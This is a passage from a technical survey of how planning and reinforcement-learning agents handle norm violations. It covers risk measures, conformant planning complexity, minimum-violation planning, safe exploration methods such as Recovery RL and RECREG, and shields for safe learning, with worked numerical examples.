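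Other measures fall between the two. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) lets a designer choose a separate risk measure for each rule. One option is conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average penalty over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For plan A, the worst half of outcomes is the quarter in which the frog dies and another quarter in which it doesn't, so the average penalty is $w/2$.

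| Measure of risk | Penalty for plan A | Plan B wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $w$ | $w > 2$ |
| Average of the worst half | $w/2$ | $w > 4$ |
| Expected value | $w/4$ | $w > 8$ |

Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold below which risk counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.3 expected kills, plan A would count as fully compliant, and the choice between the plans could depend on less important rules. The environment may also respond to what the agent does. A car that slows down near a crosswalk makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, whereas the frogs in Gardener move arbitrarily whatever the agent does.

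### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

A plan that has to work however the frogs move is a conformant plan, and finding one can take a great deal of time and memory. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compares conformant planning with easier kinds. If the starting state is known and every action has one predictable result, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem's description. If actions are unpredictable but the agent can see the current state before each move, the problem is EXP-complete and may take exponential time. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially.

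Conformant planning is hard because the agent commits to a sequence of actions and can't adjust it to what it observes along the way. The planner therefore has to track every state the agent might be in at each step. Rintanen calls such a set of possible states a belief state. A world described by $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n}$ belief states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of belief states has 309 digits.

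If the plan can be only polynomially long, the problem drops to $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice (here, a plan) works against every possible response (here, every way the frogs might move). This is still thought to be harder than the NP-complete problem of finding a polynomial-length plan in a predictable world, because even checking a proposed plan means ruling out every response that would make it fail.

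These results don't match the definition of a policy fix, though. A policy chooses an action in each state, so unlike a conformant plan, it can react to the frogs. Suppose a frog is about to hop into one of two passages and the agent must then take one. A fixed sequence of actions sets the agent's passage in advance and risks a kill either way, while a policy lets the agent see where the frog goes and take the other passage. Read literally, the definition is closer to planning with full observation, which is EXP-complete. Adam and Eiter treat it as a conformant planning problem and compute action sequences, which can be more cautious than the best policy. Neither problem is practical to solve exactly on a large board while the agent waits for its next move.

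### Planning a few steps at a time

Adam and Eiter therefore limit the search to a horizon of $k$ steps. Their $k$-policy fix is a sequence of at most $k$ actions that is optimal for those steps. The plan no longer has to reach the target, because the agent may stop after $k$ steps and plan again. On their sample board with only plants, a strict two-step fix exists. On the board with a frog, a strict two-step fix prevents violations, but the agent may miss the target.

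Even over a short horizon of six steps, an agent with four possible moves has $4^6$, or 4,096, possible action sequences. A single frog can also move in up to 4,096 ways over those steps, which gives nearly 17 million combinations of agent and frog moves. A second frog raises the number to about 69 billion. A good solver doesn't check every combination, but each extra step still multiplies their number.

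A planner with a short horizon can't account for what happens beyond it. Suppose that in a version of Gardener, the agent's highest-ranked move leads through a one-way door into a small cell. The only exits from the cell hold plants, and the agent has to move at every step. Its second-ranked move leads to a clear path.

A planner that looks one step ahead finds that neither move kills anything. The Q-ranking breaks the tie and sends the agent through the door, where it has to kill a plant on the next move. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds that every plan through the door includes one kill and the clear path includes none, so the agent takes the clear path, its second choice in the Q-ranking. The rule-checker of Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues also looks only one step ahead, which Adam and Eiter regard as the special case $k = 1$ of their framework.

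A longer horizon only postpones the problem. If the door opened onto a corridor of ten empty cells with plants at the end, the agent would need to look eleven steps ahead. For any fixed $k$, some corridor is long enough to trap the agent, so a strict fix for the next $k$ steps doesn't guarantee that another strict fix will exist afterwards.

The agent's foresight also depends on how often it replans. It can carry out all $k$ actions before it plans again, or only the first $i$ of them. When it chose the last of those $i$ actions, it looked only $k - i + 1$ steps ahead, counting the action itself. Suppose the one-way door is two moves away and the agent plans two steps at a time. If it carries out both moves before replanning, it goes through the door, because its plan ends as it enters the cell, before the kill. If it replans after the first move, the kill is within its horizon and it can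 still turn away.

Replanning also lets the agent account for where the frogs have actually gone, which partly makes up for the limits of a fixed sequence. But planning at every step runs the solver $k$ times as often as planning every $k$ steps. The agent can therefore use its computing time to look further ahead or to replan more often, and Adam and Eiter leave that choice to the designer.

### Suspending norms at a price

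Planning that tolerates violations is older than the policy fix. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a planner for agents that can't obey all their norms at once. Each norm is a temporal logic formula with a weight for its importance, and the formula is turned into an automaton. At every time step, the agent decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, it incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight and the automaton stays in its current state, so one bad step doesn't make the rest of the run count as a violation. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, discounting future penalties as Q-learning discounts future rewards.

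The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting someone who is talking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$ for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits and cleans up other messes in the meantime. Broken glass can injure the person, who changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

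In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone, and then leave the glass where it is. The call has an 80% chance of still going on when the robot arrives, so the expected cost of interrupting it is $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. Never cleaning up the glass costs $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The total of about 104 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning.

This result depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the total cost of never cleaning the room would be 200 instead of 100, and that of the warning would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass after all, even though the glass, the phone call and the importance of the norms would be the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They use discounting because it keeps the total cost finite, which the sum in the policy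 fix doesn't guarantee.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method differs from policy repair mainly in that it computes a policy from scratch before the agent acts, so there is no learned policy to preserve. It also requires the exact probability of every transition, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. If a new norm appeared halfway through a task, the method would have to compute everything again. The two approaches are still closer than these differences suggest, since the method's result is mostly a restriction on which actions the agent may take. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that another algorithm could pursue reward within that restriction, and a learned Q-table might do this.

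Their method also has an advantage over planning with a short horizon. The robot's battery holds ten units in most scenarios, and each step of vacuuming uses two. Because the planner considers the whole future, the robot interrupts its cleaning to recharge, leaving a room dirty for now so that it doesn't run flat and leave the rooms dirty forever. A planner that looked only three steps ahead from a full battery would find no benefit in recharging, and might detect the problem only when the robot was too far from its charger.

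### Minimum-violation planning in robotics

Roboticists developed a similar idea for self-driving cars. If a parked car blocks the lane, the car behind can reach its destination only by breaking the rule against driving on the other side of the road. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) shows how to compute a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest possible time.

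Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended this to the continuous motion of a car. Their measure, the "level of unsafety", is based on how much of a route must be deleted for the rest to obey a rule. Each minute on the wrong side of the road adds one minute times the rule's weight, while crossing a line adds a fixed amount. They also rank the rules in classes. Staying off the pavement comes first, not crossing a solid line second, and driving on the correct side and not crossing dotted lines share third place. A lower class matters only if two routes tie on all the classes above it.

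In one simulation, the car has to pass two obstacles in its lane. If wrong-way driving is the only violation on the route, the car returns to its own lane between them. With a penalty of 10 added for each crossing of the dotted line, returning gives a level of unsafety of 87.4 and staying in the oncoming lane gives 84.1, so the car stays there.

The algorithm improves its route for as long as it runs. In another simulation, the best route after 60 seconds scored 28.3 for violations in the third class. After 120 seconds, the algorithm had found a much longer route that scored 1.6. Here too, compliance improves with more computing time, but the search improves a complete route instead of extending a short plan. Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a golf cart at about 10 km/h on a university campus in Singapore, where it moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car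 and then returned.

These planners differ from a policy fix in two ways. They have no learned policy to start from, only a map, a destination and the rules. They also require the car to reach its destination, and minimise violations only among the routes that get there. A $k$-step policy fix minimises violations first and doesn't require the agent to arrive, so a car stuck behind a stalled vehicle could satisfy it by waiting there indefinitely, if waiting is one of its actions. The utility-based version might get the car moving again, depending on how the designer sets the penalty.

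How a violation is measured affects whether a planner is rewarded for limiting it. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give a reward for each temporal-logic formula that the whole run satisfies, so once a robot has broken a rule such as "never kill", breaking it again doesn't reduce the reward further. Measuring time spent in violation avoids this problem, but it works less well for rules against collisions, since a collision may last only a moment. The rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn builds on let each rule have its own measure, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a crash.

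The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the general aim as allowing "formally justifiable violation" of rules that a system can't always satisfy at the same time. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) applies the idea to emergencies, in which an agent has to take non-compliant actions to achieve an important goal. In all this work the violation is part of the plan, whereas the agent in Gardener has already committed an unplanned one.

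### Rules that change while the agent is acting

Some recent planners can take in new norms while running, as a policy fix does. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) consider an assistant whose user changes her mind about who should know about her health. Their system resolves conflicts between norms, then uses the result to constrain its plans.

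*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recovery after a violation. In its simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is normally forbidden. The arm plans up to three pushes ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. One version of the agent discards any push that it predicts will break the law, which resembles a strict fix. Another version is effectively a utility-based fix. It adds a penalty equal to half the width of a cell for each violation, so the arm will push the cube through the forbidden cell if this brings the cube enough closer to its target.

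The agent relies on camera images and a learned model to predict where the cube will go. Even when it discarded every push it expected to be illegal, the whole cube stayed out of forbidden cells in only 64.7% of runs. Adding a safety margin for perception errors raised this to 88.7%. A plan that is strict according to the model can therefore still break the rules in the world. Adam and Eiter, by contrast, give their solver the exact position of every plant and frog.

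Waldner and colleagues also attach a contrary-to-duty obligation to the ban on the centre cell. If the cube is there illegally, it has to leave, and the planner makes the nearest legal cell its new goal. When the researchers put the agent in violation by introducing a new rule three steps into a run, this obligation brought it back into compliance without lowering its success rate. The violation changes the planner's goal, while in the policy fix it only marks the time from which to count. However, the arm has no learned policy to preserve, so the planner can choose any legal route that brings the cube closer to its goal.

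## How has safe-exploration research brought agents back from danger?

The planners described so far start with a model of what each action does. An agent that is still learning has to find this out by trial and error, and some errors end the learning. A computer game returns the agent to the start after each failed attempt, but a robot that falls off a ledge stays at the bottom until someone picks it up. Safe-exploration researchers therefore want to know, before an agent tries something new, whether it could get back.

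To make this precise, suppose the agent has a backup policy $\pi_b$, which is concerned only with safety, and a region $G$ of states already known to be safe. Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states the agent passes through if it follows $\pi_b$ from $s_0$, and let $v(s)$ be 1 if the agent violates a norm in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s_0 \text{ is recoverable} \iff \text{for some } n,\; s_n \in G \text{ and } v(s_0) = v(s_1) = \dots = v(s_n) = 0$$

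If actions have unpredictable results, this has to hold for every possible result or, in a weaker version, with at least a chosen probability. The definition depends on the backup policy, so a better policy can make more states recoverable. The starting state must also be free of violations, so a car on the wrong side of the road is not in a recoverable state, even if its own lane is empty and it could return at once.

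### Backup policies

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to train controllers for industrial plants such as gas turbines without damaging the plants. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid a fatal transition, but has at least one action that might be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. A safe backup policy takes the agent from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of steps, without a fatal transition.

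In their simulated turbine, the agent can raise or lower the fuel $f$ by 0.05 at each step or leave it unchanged. Burning more fuel gives more power but also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The humming $h$ changes to $\max(2fh, f/5)$, where $f$ is the new fuel level, so it can build up whenever $f$ is above 0.5. A reward below −1 is fatal.

The current reward can be a poor guide to danger. A step that ends with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3 earns about 2.9, while the best possible policy averages 1.166. But that state is already supercritical, and even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, its next three rewards are about 1.9, 0 and −3.6.

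Hans and colleagues' agent therefore estimates the worst reward that would follow each action if the backup policy immediately took over. It tries only actions whose estimate is above the threshold, switches to the backup policy when it reaches an unfamiliar state, and explores gradually outwards from its starting point. In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple hand-written controller. In another, the agent learned it from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Exploration was safe in both experiments and gave enough data to learn a policy that matched the optimum. The learned backup policy was weaker, so the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily and explored a smaller area.

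The method requires exploration to start in a safe state, and the definition of a safe policy covers only safe and critical states. If the turbine survived a fatal transition, however, the hand-written controller would still reduce the humming, because it lowers the fuel whenever $f$ is above 0.4. The learned version maximises the lowest reward still to come, so it would choose a mild violation over a severe one, but it doesn't distinguish between one severe violation and ten equally severe ones.

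### Keeping a way home

Many exploration algorithms assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that this is false for most physical systems. For example, a model helicopter can't take off again by itself after a crash. They propose limiting the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return to its starting state.

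Their agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, perhaps because its fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\right] \ge \delta$$

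The average is over where the agent might be when recalled and over the environments it considers possible. The same return policy has to work for all of these environments. Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent can't tell them apart. A way home certainly exists, but any return policy has only a 50% chance of getting the agent there, so going through the door isn't 0.8-safe.

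Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the chance of return. They use the agent's average beliefs and subtract a correction for its uncertainty about each action. In the room with two exits, the average chance of getting home is 0.5 and the correction is also 0.5, so the bound is 0. Using this bound makes the agent more cautious than necessary, but lets it find a return policy and then an exploration policy by solving two manageable problems. The method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and one experiment simulated the exploration of Martian terrain. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause later obtained similar guarantees with less computation for deterministic environments in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), again starting from states known to be safe.

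An agent can violate a norm without losing its ability to return. For example, a car can drive on the wrong side of the road while always being able to get home. In Gardener, killing a plant makes return impossible if the description of the home state includes the plants, but has no effect on return if the description includes only the agent's position.

Once an agent's chance of return has fallen below $\delta$, it has no $\delta$-safe policy left, and the definition of $\delta$-safety doesn't rank unsafe policies. But the return policy is still useful, because Moldovan and Abbeel calculate it for every state, including those from which the agent will probably not return.

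### Learning to undo

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return the agent and its surroundings to something like the starting state. For a simulated running robot, the reset policy earns reward for standing upright near the origin. The two policies take turns, so the robot practises without a person resetting it after every attempt.

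The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. Before the agent takes an action, it looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If

$$Q_{reset}(s,a) \le Q_{min}$$

the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its Q-value is simply the probability of success. As the reset policy improves, the agent can go further from its starting point. The estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the agent uses several networks, 20 in most experiments, and by default aborts if any of them gives a low value.

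In a small grid world, raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly. On a task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned more reward, partly because the robot spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

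Unlike Hans and colleagues, Eysenbach and colleagues specify what happens when avoidance fails. The episode continues while the reset policy tries to bring the agent back, and the agent requests a manual reset only after $N$ failed attempts. The agent therefore gets practice in states that it should have avoided, some of which turn out to be reversible. In the puck task, allowing one attempt avoided 64% of the manual resets that ordinary training would have needed. Allowing four attempts reduced the remainder by a factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

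The reset policy tries to return the agent to its starting state, which may not be what a norm requires. A car that has stopped too close to a cyclist should move away, not drive back to its garage. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat all manual resets as equally bad, though they admit that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but didn't test this.

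### Recovery RL

An agent often doesn't need to return all the way to the start. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues train a recovery policy that takes the agent to a nearby state where a violation is unlikely. They also address a weakness of *Leave no Trace*, whose agent can learn that a state is dangerous only by getting stuck in it or a similar one.

Before the agent starts its task, the researchers collect examples of violations under controlled conditions. In the navigation tasks, they place the agent at various points and steer it into the nearest obstacle. These recordings don't need to show how to do the task. For a simulated gripper that had to lift a red block without toppling others, they recorded 20,000 transitions, of which 363 contained violations. The method still worked well with 1,000 transitions in total, but got significantly worse with fewer.

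From this data the agent learns a risk estimate, which it continues to update during the task:

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the agent is violating a constraint at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is like an ordinary Q-value, but it adds up violations instead of rewards and stops at the first one. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If that action's estimated risk is above a threshold $\varepsilon_{risk}$, the agent instead takes an action from the recovery policy, which learns to minimize this risk.

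The discount factor $\gamma_{risk}$ limits how early the recovery policy can take over. A violation that is certain to occur in $n$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{risk}^n$. One version of the block-lifting agent used a discount factor of 0.75 and a risk threshold of 0.25. Since $0.75^4$ is 0.32 and $0.75^5$ is 0.24, even an inevitable violation triggers the recovery policy only when it is at most four steps away. As with the planning horizon of a policy fix, an agent that needs five steps to escape will start too late.

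Replacing the task policy's actions complicates its learning. Suppose it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the agent away. If the task policy is trained on the action the agent took, it learns that turning away is harmless but learns nothing about driving into the wall, and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome under the proposed action, as if the environment had turned the agent away. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task.

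"Recovery RL" compares its method with five safe-learning methods and an unconstrained one on six simulated tasks, running each ten times. It scores each method by dividing successes by violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times as good as the next best method. In block-lifting, the best version used a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment. A version that chose its actions directly did much worse, probably because it was more sensitive to errors in the risk estimate.

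In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical research robot, guided only by camera images, had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method tested. The ratio measures how well a method balances success and safety, but it counts every violation equally.

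Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Recovery policy that plans ahead | Recovery policy that acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 86% | 83% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 58% | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 98% | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 27% | 55% |
| Surgical robot | Not tested | 0% |

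In ordinary block-lifting, the agent almost always detected the danger but couldn't escape, or detected it too late. The surgical robot's risk estimate gave no warning of any violation. A better recovery policy would therefore help with block-lifting but not with the surgical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor when the warning comes in time.

The episode ends once a violation has happened. If it continued, the risk would be 1 for every action, because the factor $(1-c_t)$ in the risk formula is 0 when $c_t$ is 1. The recovery policy would take over, because 1 is above the threshold, but it would have no reason to prefer one action to another, for example getting back into lane rather than staying on the wrong side of the road.

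### RECREG

Recovery RL has no formal guarantee of safety. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps Recovery RL's two policies but proves bounds on the probability of a violation. It also allows rules that depend on the past, such as a requirement in the game Seaquest that a submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. As with the travelling merchant, an automaton tracks each rule, and its state is part of the agent's state. A rule is broken when its automaton enters a state labelled "unsafe".

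The backup policy $\pi_{safe}$ learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Goodall and Belardinelli apply no discount before a violation, so a distant one counts as much as an imminent one. The safe set for a risk level $\epsilon$ is

$$S(\pi_{safe}, \epsilon) = \{\, s : \Pr(\text{the agent ever becomes unsafe from } s \text{ under } \pi_{safe}) < \epsilon \,\}$$

The agent may take the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$ for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. Recovery RL instead measures the risk of taking the action and then continuing with its usual mixture of task and recovery policies. It may therefore reject an action that would be dangerous if the task policy carried on, even though the backup policy could still prevent any harm.

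The two methods also differ in how the task policy learns from rejected actions. RECREG gives each one a value of zero, so as long as rewards are never negative, an unsafe action is never worth more to the task policy than a safe one. In Recovery RL, the task policy may keep proposing unsafe actions for the recovery policy to correct.

#### The risk budget

Small risks add up over a long episode, so the step allowances must total at most $\epsilon$. Dividing a total of 0.05 equally over 400 steps allows a risk of only 0.000125 per step. The main theorem is that if every starting state is in $S(\pi_{safe}, \epsilon)$ and the allowances total at most $\epsilon$, the agent complies with the rule with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ for any task policy.

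The proof starts from the last step at which the task policy acted. The backup policy is in control from then on, and the remaining risk is below that step's allowance. The proof also relies on each earlier step having added no more than its own allowance, which can be false if the backup policy was acting. Suppose the total allowance is 5%, with 1% for the first step and 4% for the second. At the start, even the backup policy has a 4.9% chance of an immediate violation, but none after that, which meets the theorem's conditions. The backup policy acts first, and if no violation occurs, the task policy may then take an action with a 3.9% risk. The overall risk is $0.049 + 0.951 \times 0.039$, or about 8.6%.

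The conditions therefore guarantee only that the total risk is below the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the allowances. This bound can be nearly $2\epsilon$, but it falls to $\epsilon$ if the backup policy carries no risk at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, which is reduced by the immediate risk of each step. In this example, almost nothing would be left for the second step, so the agent would reject the risky action.

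#### Three levels of knowledge

The agent's knowledge determines how well it can check the risk. In exact mode, it has the true transition probabilities and can calculate the safe set before training. In model-based mode, it estimates the probabilities by counting what happened after each action. In model-free mode, it learns the risk directly. The last two modes assume that danger always appears within some finite number of steps.

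Only exact mode is safe from the start of training. The guarantee for model-based mode requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is how far ahead it looks, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong. For a small version of Pac-Man with 8,124 states, the settings were $H = 20$ and $\epsilon' = 0.0005$. This gives about 13 trillion visits for each state and action, even without the logarithm. The formula describes the worst case, and an agent may do well with far less data, but the experiments can't have met this condition. Meeting it would also mean repeatedly trying the actions that the agent is supposed to avoid.

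The results for this game show how much the knowledge is worth. Pac-Man earns 1 for collecting a piece of food and has to avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 0.99:

| Mode | Average return | Probability of avoiding the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Model-based | 0.063 | 0.984 |
| Model-free | 0.912 | 0.894 |

With the true probabilities, Pac-Man almost always got the food safely. With estimated ones, it was nearly as safe but hardly ever ate. The model-free agent usually ate, but the ghost caught it about ten times as often as the target allowed. RECREG did better on smaller problems. In one, the agent needed at least a 0.96 probability of keeping a data buffer from running empty, and the model-free version achieved 0.961.

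For games played from images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. On the diver rule in Seaquest, the combination had a violation rate of 0.00025, compared with 0.00179 for DreamerV3 alone, and a slightly higher average score. Their earlier shielding method had a rate of 0.00020, so RECREG's advantage over unconstrained training is clearer than its advantage over other shields. In such games, any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

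The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is already in violation. Since the automaton stays in its unsafe state, the agent is outside the safe set for any $\epsilon$ below 1. The agent therefore rejects every action the task policy proposes and switches to a backup policy, which can only break ties between actions arbitrarily. Resetting the automaton, as Neufeld and colleagues do, would let the backup policy distinguish between actions again, but the guarantee would resume only if the agent were back in the safe set.

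### Learning from inside a violation

An agent can learn how to end a violation only if its training continues after one begins. *Leave no Trace* continues training when the agent gets stuck. Training can also start from varied states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) train a backup policy to make evasive movements from arbitrary initial states of the robot. When the robot later learns a task, this policy helps it estimate the risk of a collision and provides an alternative action if the risk is too high. The policy is trained to avoid collisions, but the same training could include starting states in which the robot is already breaking a rule.

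The agent would also need a score that improves when the violation ends. In Recovery RL, this would take a small change to the risk formula. Without the factor $(1-c_t)$, it becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + \gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

which adds up all future time in violation, with a discount. Take a car that is on the wrong side of the road and can be back in its lane after one more step. With a discount factor of 0.75, returning scores $1 + 0.75 = 1.75$ and staying there forever scores $1/(1-0.75) = 4$, whereas the original formula gives 1 for both. The new score resembles the sum of penalties in a policy fix, but it is an expected value instead of a worst case. It is no longer a probability, so the designer would have to choose a new threshold for handing over control.

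RECREG can govern some of an agent's behavior after a breach without changing its mathematics, if the designer writes a follow-up duty into the rule. In one test environment, a grid with some cells marked B, the strictest rule forbids the agent to enter those cells. Another rule allows entry but requires the agent to reach a cell marked M within ten steps and stay there for two. The automaton for this second rule has 22 states, so combining it with the 225-cell grid gives 4,950 states. The model-free agent earned an average of 26.5 under this rule and 21.4 under the strictest one, presumably because it could use routes through B cells.

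This has the same drawback as weak compliance in the gentle murderer case. The agent may enter B any number of times, provided it goes to M each time, because entering B no longer counts as a violation. To also discourage entering B, the designer would have to penalize it separately, which RECREG's single unsafe label doesn't allow.

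## What do shields do when a violation happens anyway?

Recovery RL and similar methods learn from experience which actions are too risky, whereas a shield's designers use a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a violation. The shield blocks or replaces those actions while the agent runs. If the model is correct and the agent starts in a safe state, the agent never violates the specification. If either condition fails, the basic design doesn't specify what should happen next.

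### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. An agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

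The designer writes one automaton for the specification, which covers the rules about the water level and the valve, and another for an abstraction of the environment, which lists what the water level might do next. The abstraction can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use, but it has to allow for everything the real tank might do.

Together, the automata define a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses how the water behaves, and the agent wins if it never breaks the specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to solve such a game, which works backwards from the violations. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the specification as dangerous. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does,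 the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states are the winning region $W$, from which the agent can stay safe forever. In game state $g$, after the observation $l$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows if the agent takes action $a$.

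The game for the water tank has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent may close it again. An agent that looked only at the current level might open the valve at 95 litres and then be unable to prevent an overflow. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain during the three seconds after it closes.

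This method treats unlikely events the same as likely ones, so it can rule out almost every action. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. They tested these on a simulated delivery drone that the wind blew off course 5% of the time. With a threshold of zero, the drone had to fly around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it could take a shorter route between buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero.

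However, the threshold doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe one from then on. If the agent takes the risky action at all four steps, the probability of disaster is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. A shield could instead deduct past risks from a budget, but Könighofer and colleagues consider such policies hard to compute and conservative, since they restrict the agent for risks that came to nothing.

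### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield acts after the choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The second kind also works with an agent that has finished training, because the agent doesn't need any input from the shield to choose an action.

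A post-posed shield can make better replacements if the agent ranks its actions, for example with a Q-table. The shield then takes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

If the shield replaces an action while the agent is still learning, the designer has to choose between punishing the rejected action and giving it the reward that the replacement earned. If the rejected action gets the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so either way the shield has to stay in place after training.

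In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only the version that ranked three actions and was not punished for those the shield rejected found the best route. In another, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

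### The traffic-light example

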